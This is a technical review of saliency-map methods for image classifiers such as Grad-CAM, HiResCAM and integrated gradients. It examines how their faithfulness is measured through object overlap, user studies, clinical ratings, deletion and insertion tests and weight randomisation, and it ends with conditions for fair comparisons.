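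Averaging the gradient can improve a map's overlap with the annotated object. In a small example, a dog fills four of a map's six positions. A fur channel has the value 2 at those four positions and 0 elsewhere. The network uses the fur only on the head, so the gradient is 3 there and 0 elsewhere. HiResCAM gives 6 at the head and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 and gives 1 at all four positions of the dog. With a cut-off at half the maximum, the correct HiResCAM map has an IoU of 25% with the dog, and the incorrect Grad-CAM map has an IoU of 100%.

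Classifiers often rely on small distinctive parts of an object, so this situation is probably common. It also explains why Grad-CAM is useful for *weakly supervised segmentation*, the task of outlining whole objects with a network trained only on image labels. Spreading the map beyond the network's evidence helps with that task, but it doesn't always help elsewhere. In two chest scans that Draelos and Carin show, HiResCAM placed the evidence for lung abnormalities in the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall.

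### Why overlap cannot measure faithfulness

Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map marks the tracks and scores badly. Overlap with the object is a valid test only if the network uses the object, and whether it does is often what the user wants to find out.

They also claim that only a proof can show that a method is faithful. That seems too strong, since the experiment with the network that could not use the bottom of the image exposed false locations. They suggest using the overlap of a faithful method to judge the network rather than the method, and conclude from HiResCAM's low scores that their networks made some use of the background. The scores don't establish this, because the IoU can be low even when all the evidence lies inside the object, as in the example of the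 dog, where it is only 25%. The share of the map that falls inside the outline would better distinguish a network that uses the background from one that uses only part of the object.

The ranking of methods by overlap also depends on object size. In experiments by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than HiResCAM on VOC as a whole (37.7% against 34.8%), but HiResCAM had the higher IoU on objects covering less than a tenth of the image (32.6% against 28.5%). A broad map overlaps well with a large box regardless of which parts of the image the network used.

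Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) report an advantage for pixel-level maps in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*. Using a pretrained MobileNet and ImageNet photographs, they measured what share of the top 1% of values in each map fell inside a human-drawn box. They did this to support their own new metric.

| Method | Share of the top 1% inside the box |
|---|---|
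| One-step integrated gradients | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.78 |
| LRP | 0.71 |
| Input times gradient | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 |

The top 1% of pixels in a 224 by 224 image is about 500 pixels, less than half the area covered by one cell of a 7 by 7 grid. For Grad-CAM, the test therefore nearly amounts to checking whether one peak lies in the box. The other methods can spread their top 1% over many places, so they are less likely to miss the box completely.

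One-step integrated gradients uses the same gradient as input times gradient, but multiplies it by the difference between the image and the baseline, which here appears to be a blurred copy of the image. That difference is large at edges and close to zero in smooth areas such as sky. The rise from 0.70 to 0.79 in the top row of the table therefore comes from the photograph and the choice of baseline, not from any new information about the network. Objects tend to have more edges than their backgrounds, so emphasising edges improves agreement with a box.

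Oliva and Lago-Fernández also give examples in which the box is a misleading test. In one photograph of a parachutist, Grad-CAM's top pixels were all in the blue sky, outside the box, yet the network was still 96% confident of the right class when it received only those pixels. In a second photograph, with a grey sky, Grad-CAM's top pixels were again in the sky, and the confidence fell to 1%. For a building at sunset, 91% of Grad-CAM's top pixels and 90% of those from integrated gradients lay in the box. But Grad-CAM marked orange sky inside the box, and its pixels gave a confidence of 4%, compared with 86% for integrated gradients. These confidences are also an imperfect standard, because they depend on feeding the network mostly erased images.

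### Whether maps help people predict a network

Another way to test a map is to ask whether people who have seen it can predict what the network will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 online participants. Participants studied images with the network's answers and one kind of attribution map, then predicted the network's answers for new images without maps. They did this three times, each time studying five images and predicting the answers for seven. For comparison, one group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the network.

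One network distinguished huskies from wolves and relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. Another distinguished between leaves of two plant families that differ in details such as veins and margins. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the participants' accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, so a value above 1 means the maps helped.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
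|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly compared with no map. On leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did. Coarse maps may suit a snowy background and fine ones leaf veins, but a significant difference from no map doesn't imply a significant difference between methods. The scores for leaves are so close that the experiment doesn't show that 1.13 is better than 1.10.

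The large gap on huskies and wolves is weak evidence about the effect of averaging. The network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which ends in global average pooling. If Colin and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at its usual layer, it gave the same map as input times gradient would at that layer. The scores of 1.34 and 1.06 would then come from one method applied at two layers, with participants learning much more from the later layer.

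None of the maps helped participants with the two fox classes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show which regions the network used, but not which features within them. Knowing that the network used the ears doesn't help much if both foxes have similar ears and the participant can't tell which feature of the ears mattered. Consistent with this, the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike in this task than in the others. Colin and colleagues also found that scores on a standard faithfulness test did not predict which maps were useful.

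The experiment is old, and its participants were lay people who spent five to eight minutes on it. But they had to apply what they had learned to new images, so it measured something that a preference for smooth or sharp pictures cannot.

### Ratings and readings by doctors

More recent clinical studies mostly collect doctors' opinions of the maps. Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, had 15 pathologists rate five methods on prostate tissue. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ produced broad regions, while integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient worked at pixel level. The pathologists rated Grad-CAM++ best. They completed 44 evaluations of ten slides, chosen because the network graded them mostly correctly, so the study measured acceptance but couldn't test whether a map would alert a doctor to a mistake.

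*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that, on breast MRI, Grad-CAM and an attention-based method had similar faithfulness scores but produced noticeably different maps when there was no lesion. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM located disease better than six other methods, but all seven did poorly compared with human experts.

Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, come closer to isolating the effect of averaging. They wanted a faster alternative to occlusion for a system that detects prostate cancer. Occlusion took 27 minutes for one slide, HiResCAM 2.2 minutes and CAM 1 minute. Their network ends in global *max* pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each channel, followed by one linear layer. If a channel has the values 4, 3 and 1 and a class weight of 2, the gradient is 2 at the largest value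 and 0 elsewhere. HiResCAM gives 8, 0 and 0, while CAM gives 8, 6 and 2. Grad-CAM would give the same proportions as CAM, so comparing CAM with HiResCAM at one layer in effect shows what averaging changes.

One experienced pathologist examined both sets of maps and judged that both showed the patterns of cancer. CAM was more sensitive to densely packed nuclei, a pattern spread over an area. HiResCAM was more sensitive to single chains of nuclei and to enlarged nuclei with halos, but gave many more false positives. This fits how the maps are computed, since HiResCAM marks only each channel's strongest response, while CAM marks everything the channel responds to.

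Krebs and colleagues still chose HiResCAM, partly because its maps agreed best with those from occlusion. Some of that agreement comes from the pooling, because covering a place that does not hold a channel's largest value leaves the pooled value unchanged. Occlusion and HiResCAM therefore tend to leave out the same places.

Other clinical studies test only region-level maps. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* asked clinicians to rate Grad-CAM and LIME. Twenty gave Grad-CAM at least three points out of five for usefulness, and six gave it fewer, some because they feared it would bias their judgement. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* measured the accuracy of three radiologists reading 912 CT images, which rose from 96.7% without Grad-CAM to 99.9% with it. The radiologists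 always read the images without the maps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same images twice. The few lesions that the maps missed or barely marked were typically faint or less than 3 mm across. On a 7 by 7 grid covering a scan 300 mm wide, a 3 mm nodule would span 7% of a cell's width.

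## Removal tests, weight randomisation and the ranking of methods

Most papers that rank attribution methods use removal tests, which hide the parts of an image that a map scores highly and measure the change in the network's output. These tests need no annotations or participants. Researchers often treat the results as a ranking of faithfulness, although the order can change with the details of the test, and a map with 50,176 separate scores cannot be compared fairly with one stretched from 49.

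### Deletion and insertion

*Deletion* replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a filler such as black, runs the network, and repeats with more and more pixels. *Insertion* starts from an image made entirely of filler and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Each test averages the output over its $L$ steps:

$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x_{+k})$$

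Here $f$ is the network's output, usually the class probability, $x_{-k}$ is the image after $k$ steps of removal, and $x_{+k}$ is the filler image after $k$ steps of restoration. A good map should give a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Muzellec and colleagues tuned their filter using a faithfulness score equal to insertion minus deletion.

Gevaert and colleagues stop deletion once they have hidden 15% of the pixels, because the image looks less and less like the training data. They also run the test in reverse, hiding the lowest-scoring pixels first, so that a good map keeps the output high. Restoring the top pixels produces the same image as hiding all the others, so insertion is equivalent to this reversed deletion if the filler is the same. Møller and colleagues describe insertion and deletion as equivalent in general, but their formula hides the most important pixels last,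 so the equivalence doesn't apply to ordinary deletion, which hides them first.

The earlier functions max(a, b) and min(a, b), with a = 4 and b = 3, show the difference. The table gives the output after one step and after two.

| Output | Order | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | a first | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| max(a, b) | b first | 3, 4 | 4, 0 |
| min(a, b) | either | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

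If a network takes the maximum of the evidence from an image's parts, one part is enough, so the output rises at once during insertion but falls slowly during deletion. If it takes the minimum, the output falls as soon as deletion begins and rises only late in insertion. Much of each score therefore depends on how the network combines its evidence, however good the attribution map is.

Both tests use only the order of the scores. For the maximum of two inputs, integrated gradients gives (4, 0) and Shapley values give (2.5, 1.5), but both rank input a first, so they get the same result on the tests. If Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets half of a map to zero, those pixels are tied, and their order depends on how the software breaks ties.

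### Faithfulness correlation and mu-fidelity

A second kind of test uses the size of the scores. Like Sensitivity-n, it hides many random sets $T$ of pixels and correlates each set's summed scores with the fall in the output:

$$\operatorname{corr}_T\Big(\sum_{p\in T} R_p,\; f(x) - f(x_{-T})\Big)$$

*Faithfulness correlation* and *mu-fidelity* are two names for versions of this test.

The result of a removal test depends heavily on whether the test removes scattered pixels or whole patches. Suppose that the effects of removing pixels add up, and that their variance within the cells of a 7 by 7 grid is 99 times the variance between the cells' averages. A map that shows each cell's exact average effect then has a correlation of $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ with the effects of single pixels. The correlation is still 0.1 when the test removes larger random sets of scattered pixels, but it is 1 when the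 test removes whole cells.

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, ran into this problem when they compared four kinds of class activation map. With single pixels as the unit of removal, every method scored between −0.04 and 0.07 on every combination of network and dataset. The idea behind the test does work on tabular data, where each column carries information of its own. In a similar test on nine tabular datasets with 4 to 124 columns, integrated gradients scored at least 0.95 on all of them.

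They therefore switched to patches. Their *region deletion* ranks patches by average score, blacks out the highest-ranked ones in ten steps, and averages the relative drop in class probability. A larger average drop is better. The patches are 32 pixels wide on 224-pixel images and smaller on smaller images. The table gives averages over 24 combinations of four networks and six datasets, with about 200 images for each.

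| Method | Region deletion |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.606 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.597 |
| NObSP-CAM | 0.594 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.572 |

NObSP-CAM, the paper's own method, estimates each channel's contribution from a set of calibration images. It did worse than Grad-CAM by 0.011, a difference that is statistically significant but tiny compared with the variation in Grad-CAM's own score, which ranged from 0.444 to 0.765 depending on the network and dataset.

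Eigen-CAM's result casts more doubt on the test. Its map shows the main pattern of variation in the feature map and does not depend on the class being explained. Its score was still within 0.034 of Grad-CAM's, and on a ResNet-18 trained on the small CIFAR images it scored better than all the other methods. In pictures with one prominent object, finding the object may be enough for a good score.

Caicedo and colleagues tested only coarse maps on images, so these results don't show how coarse maps compare with fine ones. A fine map won't necessarily do worse when the test removes patches, because the test first averages the map's scores within each patch. But the outcome then depends on how the test treats signs. For example, a patch with scores of +5 and −5 ranks below a patch with scores of +1 and +1 if the test keeps the signs, but above it if the test averages absolute values.

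### What random maps score

Scoring a map unrelated to the network shows how much of the score comes from shape alone. Muzellec and colleagues made 1,000 random maps, each with a single smooth blob, and 1,000 more with the blob's pixels scattered over the whole image. They compared both sets with the plain gradient.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Mu-fidelity |
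|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |
| Random, one blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |

On mu-fidelity, scattered random maps scored more than twice as high as smooth random maps. RISE had the best faithfulness score of all the methods, but it scored 0.34 on ResNet-50, only slightly more than the scattered random maps.

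An unrelated map should have a correlation near zero. The value of 0.310 may arise because the random sets cover different amounts of the image. Removing a larger set lowers the output more, and its scores also add up to more. The total follows the size of the set more closely when the scores are spread evenly over the image than when they all lie in one blob.

Deletion also favours scattered maps. The plain gradient beats random speckle by only 0.011 on deletion, while random speckle beats a random blob by 0.067. This is probably because scattered holes damage texture and edges everywhere and push the image further from the training data, as Balasubramanian and Feizi found with grey patches. Insertion separates the gradient map from both random maps much more clearly.

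Scattered maps score 0.059 higher than smooth ones on insertion minus deletion, although Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the metric has no apparent bias towards either kind. The difference is nearly as large as the 0.07 that integrated gradients gained from their filter. That gain is probably real, because filtering makes maps smoother and this bias would lower their scores. But a difference of this size between a fine method and a coarse one could come from the shape of the maps.

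### Tests that resemble a method

Muzellec and colleagues also suggest that removal methods score well because they optimise something close to what the tests measure, and give occlusion and deletion as an example. If occlusion and region deletion use the same patches and filler, occlusion ranks first the patch whose removal lowers the output most, so no other map can do better on the first step. Its advantage on later steps is less certain, because occlusion doesn't measure the joint effect of removing several patches.

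The advantage depends on this match. Most deletion tests remove pixels or small groups of pixels, which occlusion's large squares were not designed to rank. In the comparison by Muzellec and colleagues, occlusion scored well below Grad-CAM on insertion minus deletion. Sobol and HSIC, which perturb random sets of regions, tied for the highest mu-fidelity, as the argument implies, but RISE, which also masks random regions, had the lowest.

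Klein and colleagues provide a broader check with LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 scores. Its image tests use two convolutional networks and one transformer on three datasets. The table gives some of the methods' ranks out of 17. Region perturbation removes square patches, and IROF removes image segments.

| Method | Region perturbation | IROF | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
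| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Input times gradient | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GradientSHAP | 8 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

Occlusion does well on tests that remove patches or segments but badly on deletion, and it came 16th on pixel flipping, another test of the same family. Grad-CAM++ ranks second on IROF but 13th on insertion. A paper would therefore recommend the coarse Grad-CAM++ if it reported only IROF, but GradientSHAP if it reported only insertion.

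Klein and colleagues tested how often scores meant to measure the same property agree significantly better than random rankings would. For occlusion, input times gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, they did so in only about 27% of cases. Klein and colleagues therefore average each method's rank over many scores and report how much the ranks vary. GradientSHAP ranks consistently high for faithfulness and for stability under small changes to the image.

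An average rank depends less on any one odd test, but it still depends on the mix of tests. Adding three more tests that remove segments would raise Grad-CAM++'s average rank without changing its maps. The variation in rank between tests is also informative, since a method that finds the right patches but orders the pixels inside them badly should rank high on tests that remove segments and low on tests that remove single pixels.

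Tests of a map's simplicity have a similar bias. All three in LATEC treat each pixel separately and reward maps with few nonzero pixels. Class activation maps mostly rank as complex, although Klein and colleagues consider them visually more localised and less noisy. Stretching a 7 by 7 map to the size of the image turns a single active cell into thousands of nonzero pixels.

### Training a network to win the test

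If a score measured faithfulness well, the map with the best score would also be the best explanation. Møller and colleagues came close to testing this idea when they trained a second network to maximise insertion minus deletion. For each training image, this network ranks the pixels, and the software keeps a random number of the top ones and blackens the rest, blurs them or replaces them with random noise. Training rewards rankings for which the original network still recognises the class.

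Averaged over ResNet-50, VGG16, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, this trained method scored 0.494 for insertion minus deletion. RISE scored 0.422, Grad-CAM++ 0.390, integrated gradients 0.374, GradientSHAP 0.343 and the plain gradient 0.294. Results differed widely between networks, and on VGG16 the trained method came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. The average gap between Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients was 0.016, compared with 0.09 in the ResNet-50 results of Muzellec and colleagues.

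The filler also matters, as scores for ConvNeXt show.

| Filler | Trained to maximise the score | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The order of these three methods stays the same, but the trained method's lead over RISE falls from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur.

These results show that the score can be optimised, which is useful to anyone who wants what it measures, but they don't show that the maps are more faithful on intact photographs. The second network learns from thousands of partly erased images how the original network reacts to them. If certain patterns of black pixels make the original network predict "crossword puzzle", the second network can learn to use such patterns, which will improve its score. The Minimal Deletion Set, a separate measure on which the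 trained method also did best, cannot rule this out because it also blackens pixels until the prediction changes.

### Randomising the weights

Another common test changes the network instead of the image. It replaces the top layer's weights with random numbers, computes a new map and compares it with the original, then repeats this for each layer down until the whole network is random. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. Gevaert and colleagues point out that this is a pass-or-fail check, not a measure of quality.

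Adebayo and colleagues introduced the weight randomisation test in 2018. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed. Guided backpropagation still produced almost the same maps when the upper layers were randomised, and input times gradient still showed the outlines of the object.

Multiplying the gradient by the input produces the outlines. Suppose an image has two black pixels (value 0) followed by two white ones (value 1). The trained network's gradients are (1, 2, 3, −3) and the randomised network's are (2, −1, −2, 2). Input times gradient gives (0, 0, 3, −3) and (0, 0, −2, 2). Both maps show the white shape because the black pixels get 0 whatever the gradients are.

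Whether the method passes then depends on the similarity measure. The correlation between these two maps is −1. If the comparison takes absolute values first, as many heatmaps do, the maps become (0, 0, 3, 3) and (0, 0, 2, 2) and the correlation is +1. Taking absolute values hides the fact that the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, have reversed.

The test can also be too easy. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps with uncorrelated pixels score very well, because two samples of noise do not resemble each other. Speckled maps therefore have an advantage over smooth ones. In tests by Møller and colleagues, the average rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.016 for integrated gradients, 0.015 for GradientSHAP, −0.017 for RISE and −0.082 for Grad-CAM++. All four pass, including integrated gradients and GradientSHAP,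 which multiply gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering the gradient did not change which methods pass.

The original contrast between Grad-CAM and input times gradient is also a comparison of layers, since Grad-CAM was applied at a feature map and input times gradient at the image. For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, which ends in global average pooling. In such a network, the two methods give the same map at the last feature map apart from the final ReLU, so they would have to pass or fail together there. Grad-CAM also multiplies by its input, but that input is the feature map, which changes once the randomisation reaches the layers below.

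When weights are randomised from the top of the network down, the feature map stays the same until randomisation reaches the layers that compute it, which particularly affects class activation maps. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report that maps built by decomposing the activations, as in Eigen-CAM, barely change when the classifier at the top is randomised. This is inevitable, since such maps never use the classifier. The researchers conclude that these methods are unsuitable for explaining a particular class.

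A method that does use the classifier can also produce a map that looks unchanged after the top layer is randomised. If every channel is active only on the dog, any set of channel weights gives a dog-shaped map, positive or negative, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would both keep that shape. The similarity is correct here because the evidence for every class lies on the dog.

### When the map is used to rank networks

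Researchers also use attribution scores to compare networks. *Concept bottleneck models* first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) measures whether such a model finds each concept in the right place. Its score is the share of a concept's positive attribution that falls inside the annotated region. This is the localisation score from the grid experiments, with the annotated region replacing the grid cell. The paper reports that models consistently localise concepts poorly, even when they predict them accurately.

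The formula accepts a map from any attribution method, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose the annotated wing covers 10% of the image. All of model A's evidence comes from the wing, while half of model B's comes from the background. A map without speckle gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5. Suppose also that A's downsampling layers add positive speckle evenly over the input map, nine times as strong in total as the evidence, while B's layers add none. With input times gradient at the input, A scores (1 + 0.9)/10 = 0.19 and B still scores 0.5, so B ranks above A only because of A's downsampling layers.

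Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, give measured examples of how much such comparisons can change. They trained four networks to classify defect patterns on 64-by-64-pixel maps of silicon wafers. They explained one, a small vision transformer, with attention rollout, which traces how attention mixes the tokens from layer to layer, and the other three with Grad-CAM.

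| Networks | Method | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Attention rollout | 0.211 |
| Swin, ResNet-18 with attention modules, DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 0.432 to 0.525 |
| All four | RISE | about 0.1 |

RISE nearly removes the gap, so the gap comes mainly from the explanation methods, not the networks. Jia and colleagues argue that a method works better when it uses the operations the network uses to pass information along. They tested this on Swin because it is a transformer but keeps a spatial grid, as convolutional networks do. Swin behaved like the convolutional networks.

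Map size is another possible explanation. Swin's last stage has only 2 by 2 positions for these images, so its Grad-CAM map has four scores, while the vision transformer has 256 tokens. A deletion test based on four blurred scores has to hide large areas before it reaches a small defect. Jia and colleagues include this difference in resolution in their hypothesis, but the main comparison does not separate its effect from that of how each method derives scores from the network. When they filled the removed pixels with a blurred image instead of zeros, the order of the networks reversed.

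### Conditions for a fair comparison

An experiment comparing feature-vector-wise methods with Grad-CAM should run both at the same layer of the same network and explain the same output, either the raw class score or the probability. The methods give the same result directly before global average pooling, so an earlier layer or a network with several dense layers on top is more informative. Comparing input times gradient at the input with Grad-CAM at the last layer can still help someone choose between two ready-made tools, but it does not show the effect of Grad-CAM's gradient averaging.

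If the maps have different sizes, the finer one should be reduced to the coarser grid. Summing an input map's scores in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels turns 50,176 scores into 49 and keeps their total. Stretching the coarse map instead gives no way to rank the pixels inside a cell. The scores should be summed before taking absolute values or removing negative scores, so that speckle can cancel out rather than count as evidence. The signs of both maps should then be treated in the same way.

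The removal test should use several scales, from single pixels to whole cells. If the fine map scores better at small scales and the coarse map at large ones, that difference should be reported, since averaging over scales would hide it. The test also needs several fillers, because the ranking can depend on the filler too. Integrated gradients and occlusion have their own baselines, and a method has an advantage when its baseline matches the test's filler.

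Even with all this fixed, two maps can differ in smoothness. A useful control is to test each map on images other than its own. If Grad-CAM's map of one photograph gets nearly the same deletion score on another, most of the score comes from the map's typical shape and position. Subtracting the control score from the map's score on its own image leaves the part that depends on that image and the network's response to it.
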